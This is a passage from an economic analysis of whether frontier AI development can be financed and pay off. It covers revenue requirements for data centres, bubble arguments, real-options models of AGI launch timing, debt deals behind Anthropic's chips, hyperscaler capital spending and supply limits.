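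Some of a leader's sales may help its rivals catch up through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a better one. The developer may pay for those outputs like any other customer. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*, Anthropic has been trying to limit distillation but has not disclosed how much of its revenue comes from it.

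A shortage of computing power has probably protected prices from competition so far, because a rival with no spare chips cannot take many customers, however cheap its model is. The data centres now under construction will weaken that protection by adding computing power, just when their owners need high prices.

### Taxes and seizure

Governments, as well as competitors, may limit how much value a developer keeps. The economists Gries and Naudé (2022) pointed out in *Breakthroughs, Backlashes and Artificial General Intelligence* that a company that builds AGI may still not profit from it, because the state could nationalise the system or restrict its use.

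Even a tax that applied only to extreme profits could change the decision to build. A $1 trillion project with a 10 per cent chance of $5 trillion in profits and a 1 per cent chance of $100 trillion has an expected profit of $1.5 trillion, so it looks worthwhile. If investors expect the state to take everything above $5 trillion, the expected profit falls to $550 billion and no longer covers the project's cost, even though the developer has only a 1 per cent chance of ever owing the tax.

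Investors may reasonably doubt that any government would let one company keep $100 trillion, which is nearly a year of world output. The largest possible payoffs may therefore add little to a private developer's expected earnings, though a government that built the system itself would not have this problem.

### What $1 trillion of equipment has to earn

Today's investors need a return well before full automation. Goldman Sachs estimated that companies worldwide would put about $1.019 trillion into AI-related capital spending in 2026, according to Financial Express' *Goldman Sachs pegs global AI investment at $1 trillion in 2026*. To reach that figure, Goldman subtracted the hyperscalers' 2022 level of spending, which it treats as unrelated to AI.

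The yearly income that repays an investment of *K* over *n* years, with a return of *r* on the money still outstanding, is

*K* × *r* ÷ (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*)

If the equipment costs $1 trillion and lasts five years, and investors require a 10 per cent annual return, the owners need about $264 billion a year after paying running costs. Running costs would add about $24 billion a year, based on Epoch AI's figures for a one-gigawatt data centre.

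| Life of the equipment | No return, money back only | 10% return | 15% return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $333 billion | $402 billion | $438 billion |
| 5 years | $200 billion | $264 billion | $298 billion |
| 7 years | $143 billion | $205 billion | $240 billion |

This calculation assumes that everything wears out at the same time. If 30 per cent of the money were spent on buildings that lasted 20 years, the requirement at a 10 per cent return would fall from $264 billion to about $220 billion.

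The latest revenue figures for the two largest independent developers differ in how reliable they are.

| Measure | Yearly rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, third-quarter revenue multiplied by four | $68 billion | Quarterly revenue confirmed by the company in a regulatory filing |
| OpenAI, annualised revenue at the end of September | Close to $50 billion | Confirmed by its chief financial officer in an interview |
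| OpenAI, annualised revenue at the end of November | $50 billion | Press report citing unnamed people |

The Anthropic figure comes from Financial Express, which took the quarterly revenue of $16.96 billion from Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Both OpenAI figures come from *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. OpenAI's measure combines active subscriptions with recent usage projected over a year.

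Together the two developers take in about $118 billion a year, or 45 per cent of $264 billion. But most of the world's AI equipment belongs to other companies, which receive only what the developers pay them for computing, roughly $90 billion a year if Anthropic keeps spending at its third-quarter rate and OpenAI spends the $50 billion it expects to in 2026. Other customers have to supply the rest. The owners also use AI in their own businesses, for example to choose advertisements, but the resulting income is hard to separate from what they would have earned anyway.

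Adding up more companies' AI revenue can easily count the same money twice. If a software company charges a customer $100 and pays Anthropic $60 for the model behind the product, the customer has spent $100 but the two companies report $160 in revenue between them. A similar problem seems to explain why press reports in September put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $70 billion. According to Freedom Bunker, that figure included the gross revenue of OpenAI's partners, and the comparable figure was about $50 billion.

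TMTPost's *AI算力投资年化ROIC达15%？* reported a September 2026 Goldman study of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX. Goldman assumed an initial cost of about $42 billion per gigawatt and calculated that the six would need $1.42 trillion of revenue in total over 2028 to 2030 to earn 15 per cent a year on their 2026 and 2027 investments. That is about $473 billion a year, or $11.6 billion per gigawatt. For each trillion dollars invested, they would need $276 billion a year, close to the $288 billion that the simple sum gives once running costs are included.

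The same month, Goldman estimated that AI users would have to spend about $1 trillion a year on applications for the hyperscalers to earn strong returns, according to Al Bayan's *1.2 تريليون دولار إنفاق عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي في 2027*. This is more than twice $473 billion, at least partly because some of what users pay doesn't reach the chips' owners. Anthropic spent nearly 60 per cent of its third-quarter revenue on computing and infrastructure. At that rate, $1 trillion of user spending would bring the owners a little under $600 billion.

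All these requirements rise if investment continues. Companies that spent $1 trillion every year on equipment that lasts five years would eventually have five years' worth in use, and would need to earn $1.3 trillion a year after running costs. This is about eleven times the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, but less than 3 per cent of what the world's workers earn. A system that could do most human work might meet the requirement easily, even with strong competition. To meet it with current models, the models would have to become much more widely used, or much more useful, before the equipment wears out.

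### Whether the spending is a bubble

David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, made one of the best-known sceptical arguments in *AI's $600B Question* (2024). He started from about $150 billion a year of Nvidia chip sales and doubled it, because chips make up about half the cost of a data centre. He doubled it again so that the companies renting the computing could earn a 50 per cent margin. By this calculation, AI needed to bring in $600 billion a year, and even generous guesses about the large technology companies' AI revenue left a $500 billion shortfall.

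Cahn's $600 billion is best read as revenue over the whole life of one year's chips, so comparing it with a single year's sales exaggerates the gap. Spread over five years, it would be $120 billion a year, about what OpenAI and Anthropic now take in. But investment has also grown. Doubling Goldman's investment figure of $1.019 trillion for 2026, to allow for the same margin, gives about $2 trillion in revenue, or $400 billion a year for five years, from this year's equipment alone.

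His point about pricing has held up better. A railway owner may have the only track between two cities, whereas a company that rents out chips competes with every other owner of similar chips. New chips also reduce the value of old ones. The owner of a data centre therefore has less power to keep prices high than the owners of many earlier kinds of infrastructure.

Jim Covello, Goldman's head of global equity research, argued in the bank's report *Gen AI: Too Much Spend, Too Little Benefit?* (2024) that about $1 trillion of planned spending could pay off only if AI solved very complex problems, which he doubted it would. He said that earlier technologies such as internet shopping had been cheap alternatives to expensive ones from the start, while AI was an expensive way to replace low-paid work. His team had found that AI could update company data faster than people could, but at six times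 the cost.

Later critics have said that AI must earn even more. The headline figure in Cooter (2026), *$6T in annual AI revenue needed to pay off data center investments*, is about 12 per cent of all the pay in the world. At $264 billion of annual revenue for each trillion invested, $6 trillion a year would support about $23 trillion of equipment. Companies have bought far less than that, so the figure does not measure what today's data centres must earn.

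The strongest evidence against Covello is how much customers now pay. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.59 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*. It then took in about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and $17 billion in the third. By the end of September, existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. Businesses don't usually increase spending that fast on something that costs more than it saves, though some may still be experimenting.

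Anthropic also loses little on its operations. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and lost $567 million in the third, about 3 per cent of revenue, after paying for its research. It also reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of the year, but most of this came from changes in the accounting value of notes that investors could convert into shares. When a company becomes more valuable, so do the shares it has promised, and it records that increase as a loss even though it has paid out no cash.

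Anthropic's growth is slowing, however. Its revenue rose by about 145 per cent from the first quarter to the second and by 47 per cent from the second to the third (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). If revenue kept growing by 47 per cent a quarter for a year, its annual rate would still rise from $68 billion to more than $300 billion.

OpenAI's annualised revenue barely changed in October and November, and one person told the Journal that it was nearly 20 per cent below the company's internal outlook for the quarter. The Journal's sources mostly blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, reported that the company pointed to its advertising and cybersecurity businesses in response. OpenAI says ChatGPT advertising brings in $3 billion a year.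 The company has also committed to about $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade. If spread over four years, that spending would be nearly four times its current annual revenue each year.

Two flat months at one company are weak evidence about the whole market, especially when a disappointing product explains them. They do show how little a developer can rely on past growth. Customers' total spending on AI might keep rising while they move between suppliers, which would benefit the owners of data centres but hurt whichever developer had just fallen behind.

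Goldman has published arguments on both sides. In an analysis reported in Reporter.gr's *Goldman Sachs*, the bank estimated that AI could add up to $20 trillion of value to the American economy, including $8 trillion for companies. The companies' share is much larger than the one Nordhaus found, but it includes companies that only use AI. The analysts warned that today's biggest investors might not be the winners, because later entrants often benefit from cheaper and more mature technology. Many early users were already spreading their work across several models.

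The same analysis made a reassuring historical comparison: AI investment was less than 1 per cent of American output, compared with 2 to 5 per cent for railways, electricity and the internet boom. That comparison is out of date, as Goldman now puts AI investment in the United States at $581 billion for 2026, or about 2 per cent of output. According to Al Bayan, analysts' forecasts for 2027 would bring capital spending to a larger share of output than in any technology boom since the late nineteenth-century railways. Goldman still expects money invested over the next 18 months to earn good returns overall.

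Customers are paying for AI, but the evidence doesn't show that they will pay enough, soon enough, to cover the spending. Anthropic's revenue has grown much faster than investment in equipment, but from a much lower base. Combined revenue of $118 billion would have to double every year for about three and a half years to reach $1.3 trillion. By then, the oldest of today's chips would be near the end of their useful lives.

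### When investors lose and development continues

A bubble could burst without ending the development of AI. If the owner of a $38 billion data centre went bankrupt, its creditors would probably sell the site to somebody who wanted to run it. The original owner needed about $10 billion a year after running costs to earn 10 per cent over five years. A buyer who paid $10 billion would need only $2.6 billion a year for the same return, so could rent out the same chips for far less. Cahn likewise expected a crash to hurt mainly investors, while people building AI companies would benefit from cheaper computing.

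After the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s, many of the companies that had laid fibre-optic cable failed, but the cable stayed in the ground and later owners used it. AI chips don't last as long. If a crash stopped new investment for five years, most of the equipment bought before it would be obsolete or worn out by the end of that period.

The effect would also depend on what kind of AI people wanted to build. Developers could keep improving and selling models of today's size with existing chips. A training run that needed several times as many chips would have to wait until someone was willing to pay for them, and lenders who had just lost money might refuse for years. NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check* noted that a long slowdown at OpenAI would not automatically make demand for chips collapse, although it might make investors reconsider how much infrastructure to fund.

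AI research has survived such losses before. Gries and Naudé described how hundreds of AI companies went bankrupt after expert systems proved too expensive and unprofitable in the late 1980s. Their investors lost their money, but people did not abandon the goal. Investment recovered strongly more than a decade later, after researchers made breakthroughs in deep learning around 2006.

### What waiting is worth

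Gries and Naudé asked how long a developer would keep paying for research before launching an AGI. They used a real-options model, which treats the chance to make an investment as valuable in itself. A developer that can launch today can usually wait and launch later, and it gives up that choice when it launches.

In their model, a developer can launch what it has, continue its research or give up. Waiting means that it delays the launch while still paying for research. For example, suppose a system would be worth $750 billion if launched now. Another year of research would cost $50 billion, with equal chances of a breakthrough that raised the system's worth to $1.5 trillion and a setback that cut it to $500 billion. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, waiting is worth

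(0.5 × $1,500 billion + 0.5 × $500 billion) ÷ 1.05 − $50 billion ≈ $902 billion

The developer should wait, because waiting is worth about $150 billion more than launching. If the chance of a breakthrough were only 30 per cent, waiting would be worth $712 billion, less than launching would be, and the developer should launch at once.

Gries and Naudé used a compound Poisson process, whereas many models of this kind assume that values drift up and down smoothly. In their process, the value stays the same for a while and then jumps, and both the timing and the size of the jumps are random. An upward jump could be a technical breakthrough, and a downward jump could be a dead end, a new regulation or a public backlash. Profits after the launch follow a second process of the same kind, since new uses might appear or a competitor might arrive.

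Research costs build up with interest. If a developer spends *C* a year for *T* years at an interest rate of *r*, the total is

*I* = (*C* ÷ *r*) × (e^(*rT*) − 1)

At $50 billion a year and 5 per cent, this comes to about $650 billion after ten years and $1.7 trillion after twenty. The developer launches only when the system is worth at least

*β* ÷ (*β* − 1) × *I*

The number *β* is greater than 1 and depends on how the jumps behave. If *β* is 2, the system must be worth twice the accumulated cost, or $1.3 trillion after ten years and $3.4 trillion after twenty. The extra amount compensates the developer for giving up the chance of something better.

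The required value therefore keeps rising while the developer waits for enough breakthroughs to reach it. The expected wait is finite only if breakthroughs outweigh setbacks on average. Suppose a breakthrough or setback arrives every two years, both kinds average 10 points, and 60 per cent are breakthroughs. Progress then averages one point a year. If only 55 per cent are breakthroughs, progress halves and the expected wait for any given level roughly doubles, and at 50 per cent the expected wait is infinite.

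Gries and Naudé concluded that AGI would take too long and cost too much for most private entrepreneurs. If anyone built it, they expected the builder to be a government, such as that of the United States or China, or a very large company, such as Google or Alibaba. In their model, the cost depends on how often the jumps come and how large they are, but they did not put dollar figures on it. They based their judgement that it would be too high for most companies on the seventy years that AI research had already taken.

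The rule for when to launch is also questionable. Money already spent on research is gone whether or not the developer launches, so it shouldn't affect that decision. A high accumulated cost is a better reason for not starting the project than for delaying the launch.

A larger difference from the present industry is that the developer in the model earns nothing until it launches an AGI, while real developers sell each AI model along the way. Anthropic's revenue covered about 97 per cent of its operating costs in the third quarter, so its net cost of continuing was a little over $2 billion a year at that rate. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss of about $10.9 billion was equivalent to $44 billion a year, close to the $50 billion in the example above. Neither was a government or an established giant when it began, though both have depended on very large investors. Even if most entrepreneurs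 could never afford the project, it would take only one willing developer to build an AGI.

In the model, a developer that expects more profit after launch may also sell an earlier version that is less finished and perhaps less safe. Gries and Naudé suggested that governments could counter this by threatening the profits from an early launch until the system met a satisfactory standard. Such a threat would reduce the share of the value that a developer expected to keep, but it might delay the launch without ending the research.

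## Whether the money can be raised

A developer that expects a profit still needs somebody to pay for the system before it exists. Some forecasters thought a lack of funding would stop growth, because the cost of the largest training runs was rising faster than any budget could grow.

Ryan Carey made that argument in *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018), an essay for the research group AI Impacts. OpenAI had just reported that the computing used in the largest training runs was doubling every three and a half months, or growing almost elevenfold a year. Chips were getting cheaper far more slowly, so most of the growth had to come from bigger budgets. Carey concluded that the trend could last at most another 3.5 to 10 years, until sometime between about 2022 and 2028, depending on how much anyone would spend and how fast chips improved.

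Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, extended the same trend in *AI and Compute* (2022). They calculated that if it continued, a single training run would cost as much as the United States produces in a year within about five years. They expected growth to slow long before then, and thought developers would have to rely more on better algorithms.

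They were right that the old trend could not last. Over eight years, that trend would multiply compute by nearly 200 million, compared with about 400,000 at the fivefold yearly growth seen since 2020. But growth slowed when the largest runs still cost millions of dollars, and budgets have since risen into the billions. The argument ruled out one very fast rate of growth but gave no reason to expect spending to stop.

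The current trend has a similar limit. If the largest run costs $2 billion at the start of 2027 and the cost keeps growing 3.5 times a year, one run would cost 1 per cent of American output by early 2031 and all of it by late 2034. The growth in cost will have to slow before then, though cheaper chips and better algorithms could continue to raise capabilities after budgets level off.

### What the hyperscalers are spending

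The Financial Times counted about $410 billion of capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta in 2025. The four companies forecast about 78 per cent more for 2026. In the table, those forecasts and the third-quarter spending come from Fitzgerald, and the cash-flow figures come from Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*, which relays the Financial Times. Free cash flow is the cash a business generates from its operations minus its capital spending.

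| Company | Expected capital spending, 2026 | Capital spending, third quarter | Free cash flow, third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | $78.7 billion | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | $195–205 billion | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | $45.2 billion | $18.6 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion |

The Financial Times puts the four companies' spending for the quarter at $207 billion. Fitzgerald's total is $210 billion, apparently because it includes equipment that Amazon acquired through finance leases. Neither total covers Oracle or SpaceX. SpaceX, which sold shares to the public in June, planned to invest $88 billion this year. Including it would bring the 2026 total to between $808 billion and $828 billion.

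Fitzgerald thinks the same four companies will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports a Bank of America forecast that goes up to $1.163 trillion for "the hyperscalers", but does not list the companies in the group. SpaceX plans to spend $278 billion in 2027, more than any of the four expects to spend in 2026. That plan depends on SpaceX finding the money.

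Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4 per cent of American output in the first quarter of 2026, up from an earlier 0.7 per cent. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each took about 0.4 per cent of national output in their most expensive year, according to Deborah Stine's 2009 comparison for the Congressional Research Service. Over the several years each ran, the Manhattan Project cost a total of about 1 per cent of one year's output and Apollo between 2 and 3 per cent.

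AI investment is therefore already running at more than three times the peak rate of either project. The total so far is also larger. Since they were founded, the four companies have made over $2 trillion of capital investments, about 7 per cent of one year's American output, and more than a quarter of that came in the first nine months of 2026. (The total includes warehouses and a good deal of spending abroad.)

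Railways are a closer comparison, because private investors paid for them hoping to earn the money back from customers. British railway building took roughly 7 per cent of national output in 1847, its peak year. Many shareholders did badly, but they had already provided the money. In the past, investors expecting a return have put up much more than governments have spent on their largest scientific projects.

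### From their own cash to other people's

Until recently, the hyperscalers could pay for nearly everything from their own operations. In June, Epoch AI found that combined capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to overtake operating cash flow in the third quarter. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta then each spent more than they took in that quarter, Meta for the first time since it went public in 2012. A year earlier, those three had $36 billion left over. The four largest companies still had a combined free cash flow of $62 billion over the past twelve months, down from $209 billion.

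They have made up the difference partly with debt. By early December, hyperscalers had issued $279 billion of bonds in 2026, more than two and a half times as much as in all of 2025, according to CNA's *AI debt selloff exposes growing divide in financing its growth*, a Reuters analysis. Borrowing across the whole AI sector had passed $500 billion. Amazon alone raised about $99 billion and Alphabet about $80 billion, according to Brill (2026), in *Who pays for the AI revolution?*

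Matt Brill, who manages bond investments at Invesco, is fairly relaxed about this debt, some of which Invesco may own. Hyperscalers' debts have grown by $365 billion since the end of 2024, but their annual earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation have grown by $323 billion. He expects their free cash flow to fall to about −$200 billion in 2027 and turn positive again by 2029.

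His earnings measure leaves out depreciation, which makes companies that buy chips look more profitable than they are. A company that spends $100 billion on servers with a five-year life loses about $20 billion of their value every year, and must replace them to keep the revenue. The debts still look manageable for companies this profitable, but the margin is smaller than it appears in the comparison.

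Companies have also sold shares. Alphabet raised about $85 billion this way, and in October Meta announced plans to raise $95 billion, about $60 billion of it from a new class of non-voting shares (Hoffman, 2026, *Meta announces $95B offering to fund AI*). Nvidia agreed to invest $3 billion and AMD $1 billion (Free Press Journal, *Nvidia, AMD To Invest $4 Billion In Meta*). Both sell chips to Meta, under agreements worth about $50 billion and $60 billion, so their combined investment is less than 4 per cent of what Meta has agreed to spend with them.

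Other borrowing does not appear on the hyperscalers' balance sheets. Meta owns 20 per cent of data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that should cost $41 billion. It will put in about $8 billion and other investors the remaining $33 billion, and Meta will pay rent once the sites open in 2028 and 2029. Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, along with $152 billion of leases that had not begun and other obligations.

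### How Anthropic financed its chips

In November 2025 Anthropic announced a plan to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, when its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt financing the plan. Lenders arranged much of it before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply.

The larger part, $34.5 billion, pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs. A separate company, AI XPV Platform, borrows the money, buys the racks of chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent pays the interest and repays the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders have a claim on the racks. Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo led the lending, with Blackstone and several global banks. The lenders release the money in about sixteen stages as the chips arrive, so they never have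 much money lent without equipment to secure it.

Broadcom, which supplies the equipment, guarantees most of the debt.

| Part of the debt | Amount | Interest | Broadcom's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (senior) | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Yes |
| A2 (senior) | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B (junior) | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

Suppose Anthropic stopped paying when the vehicle still owed $20 billion of senior debt and all $4.5 billion of the junior debt. Broadcom could take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. If the racks sold for $12 billion, the senior lenders would get all of it, Broadcom would pay them the remaining $8 billion, and the junior lenders would get nothing. If the racks sold for $22 billion, Broadcom would owe nothing and the junior lenders would recover $2 billion. Broadcom's total exposure is reportedly capped at $29 billion.

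The 2.75-point gap between A2 and B is an upper limit on what the guarantee is worth, or $660 million a year on $24 billion. The guarantee itself saves less than that, because some of the gap must reflect that A2 lenders are paid before B lenders.

Repaying $34.5 billion in equal instalments over five years, at an average interest rate of about 6 per cent, would cost roughly $8.2 billion a year. That was almost all of Anthropic's annualised revenue when it announced the plan, but is about an eighth of its annualised revenue at the rate of its third-quarter sales. The lenders who committed early were betting on future growth, and so far they have been right.

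The chips also need buildings, and companies at five sites borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment, or about $10.6 billion per gigawatt. A company called Fluidstack will rent the sites and supply the capacity to Anthropic. At one of them, Lake Mariner, the developer TeraWulf borrowed $3.2 billion at 7.75 per cent and promised to complete the buildings. Fluidstack's first lease there lasts ten years. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google can cover the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a payment towards the debt. In return, Google received rights to buy TeraWulf shares.

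Broadcom has also agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes from Anthropic in place of the quarterly rent on its chips, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). The notes let Anthropic put off paying rent but give it no cash. Interest builds up at 9 per cent a year, or 13 per cent on notes issued while Anthropic is in breach. If $10 billion of rent went unpaid for five years, the debt would grow to about $15.6 billion at the lower rate and $19 billion at the higher. This agreement may overlap with the $34.5 billion of debt, so adding the two sums could count some debt twice.

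### How much of the risk sits with suppliers

Epoch AI concluded from this case that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier computing. Large investors will lend against a developer's promise to pay rent, at least when an established supplier shares the risk.

Only $4.5 billion of the nearly $50 billion, about 9 per cent, was lent without a supplier's promise behind it. The case shows that Broadcom and Google were willing to put their credit behind Anthropic, but it provides much less evidence of what lenders would do without that backing.

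Suppliers' credit is also limited. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone have described the chip deal as the first in a programme that could support more than 20 gigawatts for several developers by 2028. At the first deal's price per gigawatt, 20 gigawatts would need up to $690 billion of debt. If Broadcom guaranteed the same proportion of that debt, its guarantee would be $600 billion, twenty times the present one. Investors have already begun to charge for that exposure. Of five large chipmakers that Reuters examined, Broadcom pays the highest premium over safe benchmarks to borrow.

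The guarantees may also be worth least when lenders most need them. If a collapse in demand for AI left Anthropic unable to pay, used chips would sell for little, Broadcom would lose chip sales and Google's cloud business would suffer. Some of Anthropic's other funding has the same weakness. Google can make $30 billion of the money it has promised depend on Anthropic reaching revenue targets, so Anthropic could lose that money just when weak sales made it necessary.

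Anthropic has to pay its suppliers for much longer than its customers have to pay Anthropic. Its commitments of about $895 billion stretch over many years. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*, Reuters reported that about 80 per cent of an earlier total of $518 billion was payable whether or not Anthropic used the capacity. But many of Anthropic's customers can leave with little or no notice. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that in June customers were committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases.

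Anthropic had enough on hand to cover the $70 billion due within a year. It held $131 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's commentary on the prospectus. It also planned a share sale that could raise as much as $100 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Later years look harder. Tom's Hardware estimated that Anthropic's five largest deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers had delivered everything, about one and a half times the company's annual revenue at the third-quarter rate.

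Epoch AI's conclusion holds for a leading developer over the next year or two. After that, it depends on whether revenue keeps growing fast enough that suppliers don't have to honour their guarantees.

### When funding has stopped

The Superconducting Super Collider is the best-known case of a large technical project that ran out of money halfway. American physicists planned to build it under Texas, in a ring 87 kilometres around, to find particles that no existing machine could produce. Congress cancelled it in October 1993, after the government had spent about $2 billion and workers had dug more than 20 kilometres of tunnel.

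The collider's estimated cost had risen from $4.4 billion in 1987 to more than $11 billion. Foreign governments had contributed much less than its supporters hoped, new members of Congress wanted to cut the deficit, and the end of the Cold War had weakened the case for showing off American science. The collider could earn nothing before it was finished and very little afterwards, so nobody else had a reason to pay for it once Congress lost interest.

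AI research lost its funding for related reasons. The machine translation and Lighthill cuts did so much damage because a few government bodies had been paying for most of the work. In the late 1980s companies lost money too. Firms such as Symbolics sold expensive computers designed to run Lisp, then the main programming language of AI research. Ordinary workstations soon ran the same programs for much less, and the market for the specialised machines collapsed. Japan's government spent several hundred million dollars over ten years on its "fifth generation" computer project, which ended in 1992 without producing the intelligent machines it had promised.

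These projects depended on a few funders who could all lose confidence at once, or on products that customers could replace with something cheaper. Leading developers now have thousands of paying customers, so a single vote could not cut off their income. They are more exposed to being replaced by something cheaper, which ruined the makers of Lisp machines. Data centre owners have borrowed against specialised hardware, and a much better or cheaper chip would take away much of its value and leave them with the debt.

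A developer could also be in the Super Collider's position. If transformative AI needed one enormous training run that produced nothing useful until it worked, the developer would have no earlier models to sell and would have to ask for the whole sum based only on a promise that the run would work.

### What a squeeze would do now

Investors have already become more selective. Bonds and shares of AI companies have been falling since October because investors doubt returns will come quickly enough. The usual measure of a borrower's risk is the spread, the extra interest lenders demand above a safe benchmark such as government bonds. Reuters compared bonds due between 2029 and 2033.

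| Borrower | Median rise in spread over three months, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 0.15 |
| Chipmakers | 0.30 |
| Data centre projects | 1.18 |
| Oracle | 1.78 |
| CoreWeave | 5.57 |

CoreWeave rents out AI chips and has relatively little other income. Its unsecured bonds now yield about 17.5 per cent, and it plans to avoid more unsecured borrowing through 2027. It still expects to borrow at 7 to 7.5 per cent when it offers Nvidia chips as security, and those loans would cover more than 90 per cent of the related spending. Spreads also depend on the tenant. They rose by 0.61 percentage points for a company that leases a data centre to Amazon and by 2.9 percentage points for one that leases a campus to CoreWeave.

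Higher interest rates raise the cost of financing chips by less than these figures might suggest. A company that borrows $1 billion for equipment and repays it over five years must pay $246 million a year at 7.25 per cent and $316 million at 17.5 per cent. The rate more than doubles but the payment rises by only 29 per cent, because most of the money repaid is the original loan. Borrowers are hurt more when lenders refuse altogether or demand stricter terms. Brill says that credit investors now prefer finished projects to those still under construction, and want faster repayment and more collateral.

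The largest companies could keep investing without lenders. Bank of America's upper forecast for 2027 is $1.163 trillion of capital spending and a cash shortfall of about $163 billion, which implies that the companies would have about $1 trillion of their own to spend. Without outside funding, they would have to cut their planned capital spending by about 14 per cent, but they would still spend more than in 2026.

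This assumes that their businesses keep producing the cash. Part of it comes from AI developers, who pay their cloud bills with money from investors, so it would shrink if funding for developers collapsed. Growth in search revenue, Alphabet's other main source of cash, slowed from 19 per cent in the first quarter to 12 per cent in the third, as Chittum reported.

A fall in share prices has a less direct effect. UA.News' *Creditors scrutinize Big Tech's AI debt more closely* reports one investment manager's calculation that shares in Oracle, Alphabet and some chipmakers had fallen by 25 to 45 per cent from their June highs. The companies lose no cash, but raising money by selling new shares dilutes existing owners more. Meta plans to sell $60 billion of shares gradually at market prices, and would have to sell twice as many if the price halved. Shareholders can also press directors to spend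 less. Alphabet lost about $500 billion of market value in one day after its third-quarter results, but it did not change its spending plans for 2026 and still expects a significant increase in 2027.

A severe funding squeeze would therefore hit Oracle, the smaller cloud companies and new data centre projects first. Fewer companies could compete at the frontier, and progress would slow. If training budgets stayed flat and only chips kept improving, a fivefold increase in training compute would take about four years instead of one.

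### Whether governments could step in

The United States government could afford to rescue the frontier developers. The Manhattan Project and Apollo each took 0.4 per cent of American output at their peaks, a share that would now be about $120 billion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic together are spending on computing at a rate of roughly $90 billion a year. But replacing all the capital spending of the four largest hyperscalers would take about 2.4 per cent of American output, six times Apollo's peak share.

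The government would not have to pay for everything in cash. It could guarantee loans, as Broadcom and Google do now, and it would be much less likely than they are to fail at the same time as the borrower. It could also sign long contracts for computing, or buy data centres cheaply from bankrupt owners.

It is less certain that a government would keep paying. The Manhattan Project had a war to justify it, and few members of Congress knew what it was for. Apollo had a public deadline and a rival, yet NASA's budget peaked in 1966, three years before astronauts first landed on the Moon. A legislature might support AI while it saw a military need and then lose patience, as Congress did with the collider.

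### Power and memory chips

The strongest companies are currently limited more by supply than by money. Microsoft had $18.6 billion of free cash flow in the third quarter, but it spent less than analysts expected and cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity. Its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply.

AI chips need large amounts of fast memory, and only a few companies make it. Epoch AI found that this memory accounts for 63 per cent of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52 per cent in early 2024. In the spring Samsung was earning a record margin of 72 per cent and, according to Techzine's *Quarterly results*, expected the gap between supply and demand to widen in 2027. Until manufacturers add capacity, some of what buyers spend only raises the price. Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *AI capex is booming*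 reported that Microsoft's earlier plan to spend $190 billion in 2026 included about $25 billion for higher component prices.

Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million copies of a frontier AI agent at once. If every copy worked around the clock and did the jobs of four people, 171 million copies could do the work of about a fifth of the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers. The same memory could run billions of copies of efficient open models, so the limit depends heavily on how much computing a transformative system would need for each hour of work.

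Delays in getting electricity can cause financial problems. In November, the rating agency S&P downgraded bonds issued by the data centre company Edged Compute after problems with power transmission pushed the opening of its Chicago site into 2028. A borrower in this position owes interest before it can collect any rent. On a debt the size of Lake Mariner's, each year of delay would cost $248 million.

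Money can shorten some of these waits. Anthropic has promised to bring new generating capacity online and to pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centres. In June the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered the six regional grid operators it oversees to justify or reform their rules for connecting large users. A developer cannot change those rules by paying more, and even a rich one has to wait for transmission lines to be built.

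## How much risk the expected gain could justify

A builder that can raise the money might still hold back because the system could cause a catastrophe. The decision is simplest when the builder has no rivals and knows that nobody else will build the system if it doesn't.

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones worked out how large a chance of human extinction a planner should accept in return for faster economic growth. As in GATE, the planner wants the best outcome for people as a whole. The acceptable risk ranges from about 2 per cent to over 90 per cent, depending mostly on how much extra consumption is worth to people who are already well off and on whether AI would also help them live longer.

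### When to stop

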